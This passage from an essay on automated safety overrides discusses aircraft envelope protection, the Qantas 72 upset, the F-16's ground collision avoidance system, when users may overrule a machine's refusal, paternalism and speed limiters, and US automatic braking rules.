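The comparison is confounded because the newer aircraft also have better displays and more reliable engines, and pilots' training has changed. One way to separate these effects is to look at accidents that envelope protection could hardly influence, such as burst tyres. If those had fallen by 70% between the same generations of aircraft (an invented figure), general progress alone would have left the loss-of-control rate at 30% of its old level. The actual rate is 11% of the old level, so protection would have cut the remaining accidents by about 63%, which is a large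 reduction but well below 89%.

Even a perfectly controlled figure would not settle the argument with Boeing, because the 89% may cover soft limits as well as hard ones. Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft that now have envelope protection. A test of hard against soft limits would have to compare Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet with 777s and 787s flown by similar airlines in the same years. There would be few such accidents to count, and if one fleet had two and the other had four, chance could easily explain the difference.

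### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, describes what happened next.

The flight computers monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls if that angle grows too large. They normally averaged the readings from two of the units and used the third as a check. If one of the two strayed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The designers had not allowed for several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. When that pattern occurred, the computers acted on a false reading and pitched the nose down, as they would to prevent a stall.

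The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. By then the plunge had thrown against the ceiling almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured, twelve of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less violently, and again did not respond to the captain's stick for at least two seconds.

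This was a false intervention, and the operator was right but could not override it. A button like the one Rogers wanted would probably not have prevented the first plunge, which was over before anyone could have diagnosed it. It might have prevented the second, but only if the crew had known what to switch off. Before the first plunge, none of the many warnings on their screens indicated a fault in the flight controls. The message that the aircraft had lost its protections appeared only after the second.

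The ATSB found no other known upset caused by the same design flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister, the A340. It classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and judged the frequency acceptable under the certification rules for a hazard of that kind. A rate based on one event is uncertain, and the true figure could be several times higher. The rules also contain a value judgement that passengers never see, since they set how often a machine may injure people by mistake. Airbus then rewrote the software. This is an advantage of automation, because one correction protects every aircraft of the type, while no single correction can do the same for pilots. But the fault may be discovered only after people are hurt, as also happened with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose software responded to false readings from a single sensor.

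### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an override that takes over more completely than Airbus's limits do, but the pilot can still refuse it. In *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's own magazine, Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The override then rolled the aircraft upright, pulled it into a 5-g climb and levelled it off. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording that the student had not done this himself.

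The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. It continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, climbs at 5 g until the path is safe, and then returns control. It intervenes only at the last moment because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and an earlier rescue would often interrupt a manoeuvre the pilot had under control.

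The idea dates from the 1980s, and a working version existed by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on accident data. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, later found the data unusable because nobody had divided the accidents by hours flown. He did so in 2003 and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults.

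Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of rescues, 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since late 2014. The company developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, so it has an interest in the number, but the Air Force's own totals are close. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. An earlier AFRL count, made when the latest confirmed rescue was from July 2020, was 11 pilots and ten aircraft. Shapiro reports that officials expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, a total it has already passed.

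Each rescue involves a guess about what the pilot would have done otherwise. In one case Lockheed Martin describes, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. But the guess is a good one when the pilot is unconscious and the jet is seconds from the ground. Other forces seem persuaded. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install it on its F-16s.

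The override is soft because a conscious pilot can cancel a recovery. The machine has the last word only when the pilot is unconscious. The hard case is a pilot who is awake but has lost track of which way is up, and who cancels a recovery he needs. The Paris crash raised the same dilemma about the accelerator.

Test pilots had their own reasons to be wary of a computer that could take control of the aircraft. They came to trust the system largely because its developers had worked to eliminate needless recoveries and had matched the manoeuvre to what a pilot would choose to fly. Training then let pilots see for themselves how reliable it was. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied the culture and organisation around those test pilots as well as the machine's performance, and Niedober (2014) followed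 with a study of the engineers. Test pilots are unusual, though, because they watch a system fail and improve over months, while a pilot in an ordinary squadron, like a driver buying a car, receives it finished.

### A strict order of priorities

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority. "Do no harm" means the system must not send the jet out of control, exceed the aircraft's or the pilot's limits, or put either in danger. "Do not interfere" means it must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation, and act only when the jet would otherwise crash. Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, comes last.

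The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions for other aircraft, explains what the order means in practice. If the system cannot confirm from its sensors which way up the aircraft is, it turns itself off, because a recovery based on bad data could fly a working jet into the ground. It also does nothing if it cannot confirm that a crash is coming.

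Under a strict order of priorities, no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. The weighing formula instead adds harms together, so enough of one can outweigh another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers must choose between two versions of the software for 100,000 flights, on which ten jets would crash without it. One version prevents eight crashes and makes two needless recoveries. The other prevents nine crashes but makes 200 needless recoveries.

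If a crash is as bad as 1,000 needless recoveries, the quiet version does as much harm as 2,002 needless recoveries and the eager version as much as 1,200, so a weighted sum favours the eager version. A strict order favours the quiet version, and would do so even if the eager version prevented all ten crashes. Described this way, the strict order seems indefensible, because following it lets a pilot die to spare other pilots some annoyance.

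The calculation assumes, however, that pilots leave the system on. The FAA VAIL Project expects them to turn off anything that constantly interferes, and the UN braking rule's drafters had the same worry about drivers. If pilots switch off the eager version on more than about 9% of flights, regardless of how dangerous those flights are, the weighted sum favours the quiet version too. Needless recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot near the ground, which makes them more harmful. The strict order is therefore best understood as a rule of thumb about how pilots behave, and need not mean that their convenience matters more than their lives.

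Designers also can't apply the order literally. Every recovery carries some risk of harm, and doing nothing never interferes, so a system that put those two priorities absolutely first would never act. Flight tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro, but that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. Designers therefore have to read "do no harm" as "keep the risk of harm below some level", and do the same for interference. These two limits serve as the weights that the strict order seemed to avoid, and somebody still has to choose them.

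So far the choice has worked well for the F-16. The FAA VAIL Project says the equipped jets had no such crashes in more than eight years. But the F-16 is an easy case, because the pilot who would suffer the interference is usually the person whose life is at stake. In a car, ranking "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" would put the driver's comfort ahead of a pedestrian's life.

### Which refusals a user may overrule

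In their short position paper *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose a general answer to who should have the last word when a robot or other autonomous machine declines a user's command. They argue that the machine should always give its reasons, and that whether the user may overrule it should depend on those reasons. The right-hand column of the table adapts examples from the paper.

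| Why the machine refuses | May the user overrule it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | No | A robot told to bring a sandwich finds no food in the house |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A medical robot objects to a risky approach that the surgeon thinks necessary |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No | An industrial robot protects workers nearby |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | A robot taxi declines to drive off-road |
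| The command is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A robot taxi declines an illegal U-turn |
| The command is inefficient | In an emergency | A cleaning robot leaves a spill to another robot already due to clean it |

To overrule the machine, the user must show that she has the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the objection is ethical or legal, she must also argue the point with the machine in a structured dialogue. Slavkovik and colleagues treat machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they think someone who understands that a command breaks a norm and accepts liability should be able to insist on the command.

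The distinction between danger to oneself and danger to others is attractive, and it matches the usual objection to paternalism. It rests on consent, since a worker standing near a robot has not agreed to the operator's risk and cannot stop it. The scheme is less clear in borderline cases, such as the paper's example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross while a driver is running a red light. The text lists this among the commands that no user should be able to force, but the danger is to the user, so by the table's rules she could insist. The most likely way to reconcile the text and the table is to assume that she does not know about the car and so has not accepted the risk. The table would then need to add that the user may overrule the machine about a danger to herself only after it has told her what the danger is.

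The table's row on ethics is more problematic. Another example is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. According to the table, its user could insist that it send them. Accepting liability does little for the people who lose their savings, especially if the sender cannot be found or cannot pay. If bystanders are protected from physical danger because they have not consented to it, the same reason applies to victims of fraud.

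A minibus driver wants to cross a flooded road with six passengers aboard, but the bus stops him because the water is too deep. If he were alone, he could override it and accept liability. The table does not directly cover the case with passengers, because it has no row for people who ride in the machine without controlling it. By the paper's reasoning, they belong with the nearby workers, since they have no way of overriding the risk, and the driver should not be able to force the bus on. His willingness to accept liability makes no difference, because money cannot undo a drowning and he might drown too.

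If all six passengers are adults who know how deep the water is and ask the driver to go, the argument from consent no longer supports the refusal. It would still apply to a child on board, or to rescuers who might have to come for them. In practice, the bus cannot reliably determine who has agreed, and passengers may feel unable to object once the driver has made up his mind. That favours a hard limit whenever anyone besides the driver is aboard, provided that staying put is safe.

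An airliner can't stop in midair, so when a pilot sees a mountain ahead and pulls for 3 g, refusing him puts the passengers at risk, and so does obeying him. The table covers only the danger of doing what the user asks, so a machine that followed it could keep to its limit and fly into the mountain. On Qantas 72, such a machine would have refused the captain to protect the passengers, and it would have been mistaken about the danger. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines are sometimes wrong, but a flat "no" for danger to others removes the user's veto where a mistake can hurt the most people. A better rule would depend on whether the user or the machine is more likely to be right in that kind of situation, and on how bad each one's mistakes would be.

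### Blame when the car acts wrongly or fails to act

Awad et al. (2020) studied whom the public blames, as distinct from who is legally liable, by asking Americans to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In each story, a main driver steered while a standby driver watched and could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. A human driver with a machine on standby corresponds to a safety override.

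The stories came in two kinds. In one, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the standby driver failed to swerve away. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the work, give the average ratings, which combine both questions. These are the results of the first experiment, which had 786 participants, for a human driver with a machine on standby:

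| What went wrong | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| The machine wrongly overrode the human | 19 | 84 |
| The human erred and the machine failed to override | 78 | 53 |

When only the machine erred, people blamed it about as much as a human who made the same mistake, but they blamed it less if the human driver also erred. The human's involvement caused this difference. In a car with two machine drivers, each machine received a blame score of about 68 for the same failure.

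There is reasonably good evidence that the public blames humans more than machines, but not that it blames them much more. When both drivers were at fault, the human's blame rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two experiments and 11 points higher in the fourth, which presented the crashes as realistic newspaper articles. The gap was under three points in the last experiment, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. In the third experiment, the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The 2018 version of the paper analysed 586 people in the relevant conditions and found no reliable gap, while the published version analysed 389 and found a small one.

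Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when human and machine fail together, so they suggest that safety standards may have to come from federal law. The ratings also suggest how blame might influence a carmaker's choice of threshold. The pedestrian dies in both stories, but the machine gets 84 points of blame for a wrongful override and 53 for failing to override. A company that put those two numbers into the weighing formula would have its cars override the driver only when the probability of danger exceeded about 61%. For the pedestrian, both errors are equally bad, so the right threshold would be 50%. Companies do not set thresholds from survey ratings, but their worries about headlines and lawsuits also push them toward a higher threshold.

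All the crashes were hypothetical, and respondents did not hear the distressing details or the commentary that surround real ones. In the stories about wrongful overrides, it was not the human's job to correct the machine, so these stories fit a hard limit better than a soft one. If a driver could have cancelled the swerve by pressing a pedal and did not, people might count that as her mistake as well. The case would then resemble the joint failures, in which more of the blame fell on the human. Awad and colleagues did not test this, but if people do judge this way, a driver who gains the right to cancel an override also takes on some of the blame for the overrides she fails to cancel.

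## Speed limiters and the ethics of protecting people from themselves

Slavkovik and colleagues would let people overrule a machine when they endanger only themselves, but not when they endanger others. John Stuart Mill made the same distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Under this principle, friends may plead with a man who is drinking himself to death, but the state may not force him to stop.

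A limiter that keeps a car within the speed limit protects both the driver and other people, so it is not obvious how to classify it under Mill's distinction between restricting people for their own good and restricting them to prevent harm to others. The classification matters because many liberals think paternalism cannot be justified, whereas a limiter that prevents harm to others may need only the justification that speed limits already have.

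### Impaired and informed choices

Mill made an exception for people who do not know what they are doing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and the man knows it, the bystander should let him cross.

Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism overrides a choice that is not fully the person's own because they are ignorant of the facts, drunk, delirious or under duress. Hard paternalism overrides the choice of a competent adult who understands the risk. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, though he would also allow a brief interference to find out whether a choice was fully the person's own. His terms are unrelated to soft and hard limits, which differ in whether the driver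 can override them. An alcohol lockout is a hard limit, but it is soft paternalism so far as it protects someone too drunk to judge the danger.

Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism, which philosophers widely use, has three conditions:

1. The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person has not consented.
3. Whoever interferes does so only because he believes it will benefit her or protect her from harm.

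An anti-paternalist can reasonably object only to a restriction that has no sufficient reason besides concern for the people it restricts. A council that closes a rotten pier to protect the bathers underneath is not being paternalistic towards the anglers on top, even if it is also glad that the anglers will not fall in. Protecting the bathers justifies the closure, and the council's concern for the anglers does not change that.

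Drivers speed for reasons that fall on both sides of Feinberg's line. *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2023) points out that much speeding is deliberate but some is error, as when a driver presses the pedal too hard, forgets to slow down at the edge of a village, or believes the limit is higher than it is. A car that slows her in those cases does what she would have wanted, like the bystander at the bridge. If she has read the sign and decided to ignore it, slowing her for her own good would be hard paternalism.

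### Machines and designers as guardians

In 2006 Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas introduced the term "technology paternalism" for machines that act autonomously, supposedly for people's benefit, in ways those people cannot overrule. They proposed giving users a general right to the last word. A machine without an override applies its rule every time, even when a human guardian might be persuaded to relent. Because a machine has no beliefs about anyone's welfare, Dworkin's third condition can apply only to the people who specified what it does.

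In an article for The Conversation, Jason Millar, who works on the ethics of engineering, imagines a driverless car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar asks who should decide, whereas most discussions ask what the car should do. He compares the occupant to a cancer patient, who has the right to accept or refuse chemotherapy even if the doctor disagrees. A designer who fixes the answer in advance takes over a deeply personal choice, which Millar calls "paternalism by design". In his academic work, he describes such a technology as a moral proxy. In medicine, a proxy decides for a patient who cannot. Patients can often choose their proxy, but drivers do not choose the engineer who decides for them.

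Millar's comparison with medicine fails when a car must sacrifice either its occupant or a child. Someone who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, but a driver who sets the car to protect its occupant decides that the child will die. Her autonomy may entitle her to a say in whether she is sacrificed, but it doesn't give her authority over the child's life. Millar's argument is more convincing when the user bears all the risk, as when a wheelchair's safety system prevents its user from attempting a kerb she thinks she can manage.

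Designers decide less about speed than they do in the tunnel case. A public authority sets the limit, and voters can push for a different one. The carmaker's engineers still decide what happens when the camera and the map show different limits, and how hard a driver must press the accelerator to override the limiter.

### How a car enforces a limit

Intelligent speed assistance, or ISA, finds the speed limit with a forward-facing camera, a digital map linked to GPS, or both, and the car displays it. When the driver exceeds the limit, an advisory system warns her with a light and a sound or vibration. An intervening system pushes the accelerator pedal back against her foot or reduces engine power so that the car stops gaining speed.

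The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new types of vehicle since July 2022 and in every new vehicle sold since July 2024. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that carmakers may choose how the system responds to speeding, but it must at least warn the driver. The warning must come six seconds after the car passes the limit, and one second sooner for every 10% over the limit. A system that controls speed must step in after 1.5 seconds.

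EU law lets drivers override a speed limiter by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until they next start the car. It also forbids systems that make it impossible to exceed the limit, although some philosophers want the law to require them.

The United States has no such rule for ordinary drivers, but some legislatures have passed limiter laws for people with repeated or extreme speeding offences. The District of Columbia did so in 2024, and Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025. In the two states, people who would otherwise lose their licences or wait longer to get them back can drive with a limiter instead. Reagan and Cicchino compare these limiters to the alcohol interlocks that courts impose on drunk drivers. An offender who accepts a limiter to keep a licence has consented only under pressure, so Dworkin's second condition is hard to apply. The third is easier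 to apply, because a legislature that singles out dangerous drivers is plainly thinking of the people those drivers might hit.

### What the trials found

Lai and Carsten ran the main British field trial, which lasted six months and compared each driver's speeds before, during and after a period with an intervening speed limiter. On roads with a 70 mph limit, the 85th-percentile speed, which 15% of drivers exceed, was about 80 mph beforehand. It fell to about 70 mph while the limiter was on and returned to about 80 mph afterwards. The return to old speeds is good evidence that the limiter caused the change.

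The drivers could override the limiter, and did so for 16% of the distance they drove on 70 mph roads and 13% in 20 mph zones. Young drivers and men used the override most. They also report more violations than other drivers, so the people the limiter could help most were the most likely to override it.

Lai and colleagues used the changes in speed to estimate how far injury crashes would fall if every car had ISA. The estimates were 3% with warnings alone, 12% with a limiter that drivers could override and 29% with one that they could not. These are model projections, since no country has fitted hard limiters to all its cars and counted the crashes. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, and SWOV's *Speed and speed management*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute, also rates intervening systems above advisory ones.

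Volunteers for such trials may differ from other drivers. One project had great difficulty recruiting people despite offering them 30% off their insurance. Carsten (2012), in *Is intelligent speed adaptation ready for deployment?*, noted that large-scale use was still far from guaranteed after thirty years of research, even though the technology had clear effects on speeding and users were generally positive.

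### Two arguments for compulsory limiters

The philosopher Jilles Smids argues that both warning and limiting versions of ISA should be compulsory in all cars. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Drivers speed often.
2. Speeding imposes unacceptable risks of harm on other road users.
3. The prevention of such harm justifies restricting drivers, and it is already the reason for making speeding a crime.
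4. ISA would prevent much of the harm, and its costs to drivers are acceptable.
5. The state should therefore require it.

The second premise is true of speeding in general but not of every instance. Someone driving at 72 mph on an empty motorway endangers others very little. Smids can reply that the law prohibits speeding whether or not the particular driver is dangerous, and that a limit works only if it applies generally. Some critics will also resist the third premise's move from punishing an act to making it impossible, since a fine leaves the driver free to break the law and answer for it later.

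A 2023 article, *Need for speed?*, takes that step explicitly and argues for a limiter that drivers cannot override. It relies on what it calls the Principle of Required Prohibition, under which the state ought to regulate the design of a product if four conditions hold:

1. Regulation can significantly reduce the harm that users do to others through illegal use of the product, without causing comparable harm to people who obey the law.
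2. That use ought to be illegal.
3. The regulation leaves every significant lawful use possible.
4. There is no other feasible and more efficient way to avoid the harm.

The article tests the principle on an imaginary assault rifle whose computer blocks every illegal shot and permits every legal one. If such rifles were cheap, selling ordinary ones would be hard to defend. Owners of the computerized rifles would lose only the ability to shoot people illegally, and a wish to keep that option deserves little weight. Likewise, a driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit loses only the option of speeding. The article adds that regulating cars is more urgent because speeding is far more common than shooting people.

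It estimates that hard limiters would cut fatal crashes in the EU by 25 to 50%, saving 7,500 to 15,000 lives a year, but this assumes about 30,000 deaths a year. Recent totals are nearer 20,000, so the same percentages would still save 5,000 to 10,000 lives. A limiter with an override would save some of those lives too. On Lai's figures, it would achieve about 40% of the reduction in injury crashes, so the case for removing the override rests on the other 60% of the reduction, which is 17% of all injury crashes.

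The fourth condition doesn't fairly compare a hard limit with a system that drivers can override. If "more efficient" means preventing more harm, the condition favors the hard limit even when the system with an override is almost as effective and much less intrusive. Suppose better design raised that system's effect from 12% to 27%, two percentage points below the hard limit's. Most people would think those two points a poor reason to remove the driver's control, but the principle would still require it. The principle would be more plausible if it required the extra safety to justify the extra restriction.

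### Whether a limiter is paternalist

Both arguments are deliberately based on harm to others, not on the driver's own good. A legislature that accepted either one would therefore not meet Dworkin's third condition and would not be acting paternalistically. In 2021, crashes involving speeding killed 12,330 people in the United States, 29% of all road deaths. Many of the dead were the speeding drivers, but the other deaths would still give a government reason to act.

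Some arguments for ISA do appeal to drivers' interests, such as fewer speeding tickets and cheaper insurance. Day and colleagues found that many drivers thought emphasizing such personal benefits would help people adopt it. Advertisers can make these arguments without making the law paternalist, just as the council may tell the anglers that the pier was unsafe for them too.

A speed limiter is harder to justify for a woman driving alone on a straight desert road at night. Her speed endangers almost nobody else, so a limiter that slows her mainly protects her. The state can reply that it can't be sure from a camera or map that the road is empty. That reply appeals to the safety of others, but it is weak where the roads are almost always empty. The more a limiter's design ignores differences in risk to others, the more its effect on drivers like her resembles hard paternalism.

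Designers could reduce the problem by adjusting the limiter to the type of road. Reagan and Cicchino suggest intervening sooner near schools and in city centres, and allowing a wider margin on fast roads with separate traffic streams and no pedestrians. Mill would have had reason to approve, since the restriction would then match the risk to others more closely.

Opposition to safety rules does not follow the philosophers' distinction between protecting people from themselves and protecting others either. Airline passengers fasten their seat belts with little protest, although the belts chiefly protect the wearer, while speed limits and drink-driving laws, which protect others, have met fierce resistance. Drivers may dislike a limiter because it takes away a freedom they enjoy, regardless of whom it protects.

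### Emergencies and wrong limits

The usual reason for keeping an override is that breaking the limit is sometimes safer. On a British single carriageway, a car limited to 60 mph may be overtaking a lorry doing 50. If the car has to gain 50 metres on the lorry, the driver needs about 11 seconds at 60 mph, and about 600 metres of clear road if another car is approaching at 60 mph. At 70 mph, she would need less than six seconds and about 325 metres. A simulator study found that a limiter without an override could impair overtaking in some situations.

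*Need for speed?* replies that simulator drivers with limiters overtook less often, and that the lives saved would far outnumber those lost. Smids adds that drivers should accept some extra risk to reduce the risk they impose on everyone else. That is fair to the driver who is overtaking, but the people in the oncoming car would be in the same collision and might not have been speeding. Advice to overtake less also does not help a driver who is already alongside a lorry when a car comes round the bend.

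A hard limiter would also apply in medical emergencies. It would stop a father from speeding to get a bleeding child to hospital, even though courts in many countries might excuse him. The article's proposal would exempt police cars and ambulances but not private cars.

Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding intentions to override Intelligent Speed Assistance prior to widespread availability*, judge that situations in which speeding reduces the risk of a crash are very rare. Yet in the British trial, drivers overrode the limiter for more than a tenth of the distance in 20 mph zones, which cannot all have been emergencies. One compromise would permit a few seconds above the limit and then require a pause before the next burst. It would allow a driver to finish overtaking without letting her cruise at 90, though it would not help the father.

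The car may also have the wrong speed limit. A camera can miss a sign behind a lorry or read one meant for a slip road, and a map may be out of date. Overestimating the limit leads to missed interventions, and underestimating it leads to false ones. With a hard limit, a false intervention could hold a driver to 30 mph on a motorway with traffic closing in behind.

This objection weakens the 2023 argument more than the overtaking objection does, because the harm falls on people who are obeying the law, whom the principle's first condition protects. Whether that condition holds depends on how often such errors happen, and the article gives no error rate. A cautious design could firmly limit speed only when the camera and map agree, and otherwise only warn the driver, much as the F-16's recovery system turns itself off when its sensor data is unreliable.

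*A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri, 2025) classifies over 100,000 of more than two million complaints to the American regulator, NHTSA, as related to ISA. This count is a poor guide to how often ISA misreads a speed limit, because the keyword filter caught general problems with engines, brakes and cruise control. Some of the complaints date from as early as 1982, long before any car on sale had ISA.

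### Liberty and the worth of obeying by choice

Speeding can restrict other people's liberty, though opponents of limiters often speak as though only drivers had a liberty at stake. Davis (2019), in *Ethics and road safety*, distinguishes drivers' "freedom to" from other people's "freedom from", and argues that road policy has unethically favoured the first at the expense of vulnerable road users. A child who cannot walk to school because of fast traffic, for example, has lost a freedom. The driver's gain from speeding is often small by comparison. Driving ten miles at 80 mph instead of 70 saves just over a minute.

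That answers the claim to a right to speed, but people can also object to enforcing speed limits through technology. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries that if the state gets used to controlling behaviour this way, limiters could be a step towards a totalitarian society. *Need for speed?* calls this speculative and compares limiters to the barriers that keep cars out of pedestrian streets. It adds that a government that required limiters while raising speed limits would hardly be moving towards tyranny. The comparison with barriers is more reassuring for limiters that only read signs than for those that report where the car has been, since barriers don't record who drives up to them.

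Brownsword's deeper objection is that people who cannot do wrong no longer take part in a moral community. A driver does something admirable when she slows down outside a school because she cares about the children, but not when the car slows down for her. The article replies that she still has plenty of other moral choices to make, such as whether to tailgate or look at her phone. It adds that if carmakers designed cars that could smash through pedestrian barriers, drivers would gain another wrong to refrain from, but nobody would think that an improvement.

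The reply refutes the idea that every option to do wrong is worth keeping. Brownsword could still say that habits of restraint need practice, and that drivers who rely on a limiter will be worse without one. The British trial offers a little evidence against this. Speeds on 70 mph roads were about the same after the trial as before it, so several months with a limiter apparently had no lasting effect on drivers' self-control there. A related study by Chorlton and Conner found that drivers' intentions to speed were weaker after a trial, which is mildly encouraging, although they may not have driven more slowly as a result. Neither result shows how a limiter would affect someone who learns to drive with one and never drives without it.

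Even if Brownsword is right that speed limiters deprive drivers of moral practice, a driver who values obeying the limit by choice cannot reasonably ask pedestrians to bear a higher risk of death so that her obedience means more.

### What drivers say they would accept

In 2023, Reagan and Cicchino surveyed 1,802 American drivers by telephone and online. They randomly assigned each person to read about one of three systems that drivers could override. The table shows their results beside the crash estimates from Lai and colleagues.

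| Type of ISA | Estimated fall in injury crashes | Find it acceptable | Would leave it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 3% | 64% | 61% |
| Pedal that pushes back, with override | 12% | 50% | 48% |
| Limiter, with override | 12% | 52% | 45% |
| Limiter without override | 29% | not asked | not asked |

Drivers prefer the least intrusive system. After Reagan and Cicchino adjusted for differences such as age and speeding habits, the gaps in acceptability were no longer statistically significant, but people were still 28% more likely to say they would leave a warning on than a limiter. Nearly half of those who read about a system that intervenes said they would override it frequently.

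Of those who read about the limiter, 59% thought it a good idea to require it in all new cars, but only 45% agreed they would keep their own switched on. At least 14% therefore favoured the requirement without agreeing to leave the system on. Some may want other people to slow down. Others may dislike driving the only slow car on the road, since drivers in earlier studies feared becoming "rolling speed bumps" and attracting tailgaters. A universal rule would partly address that concern by slowing other cars too.

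Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues found a similar mixture among 286 licensed drivers in California, recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Of these, 181 said ISA intruded on driving freedom, yet 155 supported making it compulsory in new vehicles. At least 50 people must have held both views, and apparently thought the loss of freedom was worth it. Only six preferred a system that controls speed without the driver's input, so most supporters of a mandate probably had a milder system in mind. The sample was not random. About half the respondents said they had driven a car with ISA, a surprisingly high share for the United States, so some were probably thinking of another feature.

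To find out why drivers would override ISA, Rowe and colleagues surveyed 121 people from a volunteer list of staff and students at the University of Sheffield. Only six of them regularly drove a car with ISA. Attitudes to overriding predicted the intention to do it far better than the views of friends and family did, and a driver's sense of being able to override added nothing to the prediction. Beliefs about safety, such as that an override would help in an emergency, contributed about as much to those attitudes as beliefs about getting there faster and enjoying speed.

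The belief that an override would be useful when the car had the wrong limit was associated with the second set, so these drivers may have seen a wrong limit mainly as a cause of delay. However, the association was weak, and nearly everyone was imagining a system they had never used. Day and colleagues interviewed 20 British owners of intervening systems, of whom six always drove with the system on, 11 used it for some journeys and three never used it. Both owners and non-owners generally accepted ISA provided they could override it or turn it off.

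These findings help predict whether people will use a system and whether a mandate would last. Opinion can also change, and a government can try to change it. Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) describes a study of people with a professional interest in the technology. Half of those who favoured intervening systems thought starting with warnings could build public trust.

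Drivers' acceptance of a limiter is much weaker evidence that it is justified. If the limiter is meant to protect drivers from themselves, approval from 59% of them is not consent from the other 41%. Drivers should not be the only people with a say if its purpose is to protect third parties. The company that ran Reagan and Cicchino's survey turned away 296 people because they drove less than once a week. Those people encounter speeding cars mostly as pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, and their answers might have been quite different.

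The difference is clearest in the margin above the limit. Of those who read about the limiter, 25% would accept it if it acted at 1 to 2 mph over, compared with 54% if it acted only at 10 mph over. A carmaker that followed this preference everywhere would let drivers do 80 on a 70 mph motorway and 30 in a 20 mph street, where the extra 10 mph greatly reduces a pedestrian's chance of surviving a collision.

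## Who writes the rule, and how the public can change it

A government can protect people whom a carmaker's customers overlook by writing a safety rule. In the United States, NHTSA did this for automatic emergency braking in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). Congress had ordered a braking standard in the 2021 infrastructure act, which also contains the drunk-driving mandate, but left the agency to choose the speeds, tests and deadline.

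### What the standard requires

The standard covers new cars, vans and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded, and most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA (2024) summarises the requirements in its reply to carmakers' objections. A car must brake automatically when it is about to hit a vehicle ahead at about 6 to 90 mph, or a pedestrian at about 6 to 45 mph. In track tests at up to 62 mph, it must not touch the target. It must also warn the driver of an impending collision and show a light when the system is not working properly.

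The pedestrian tests use a mannequin and are run in both daylight and darkness. They include darkness because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to the original rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

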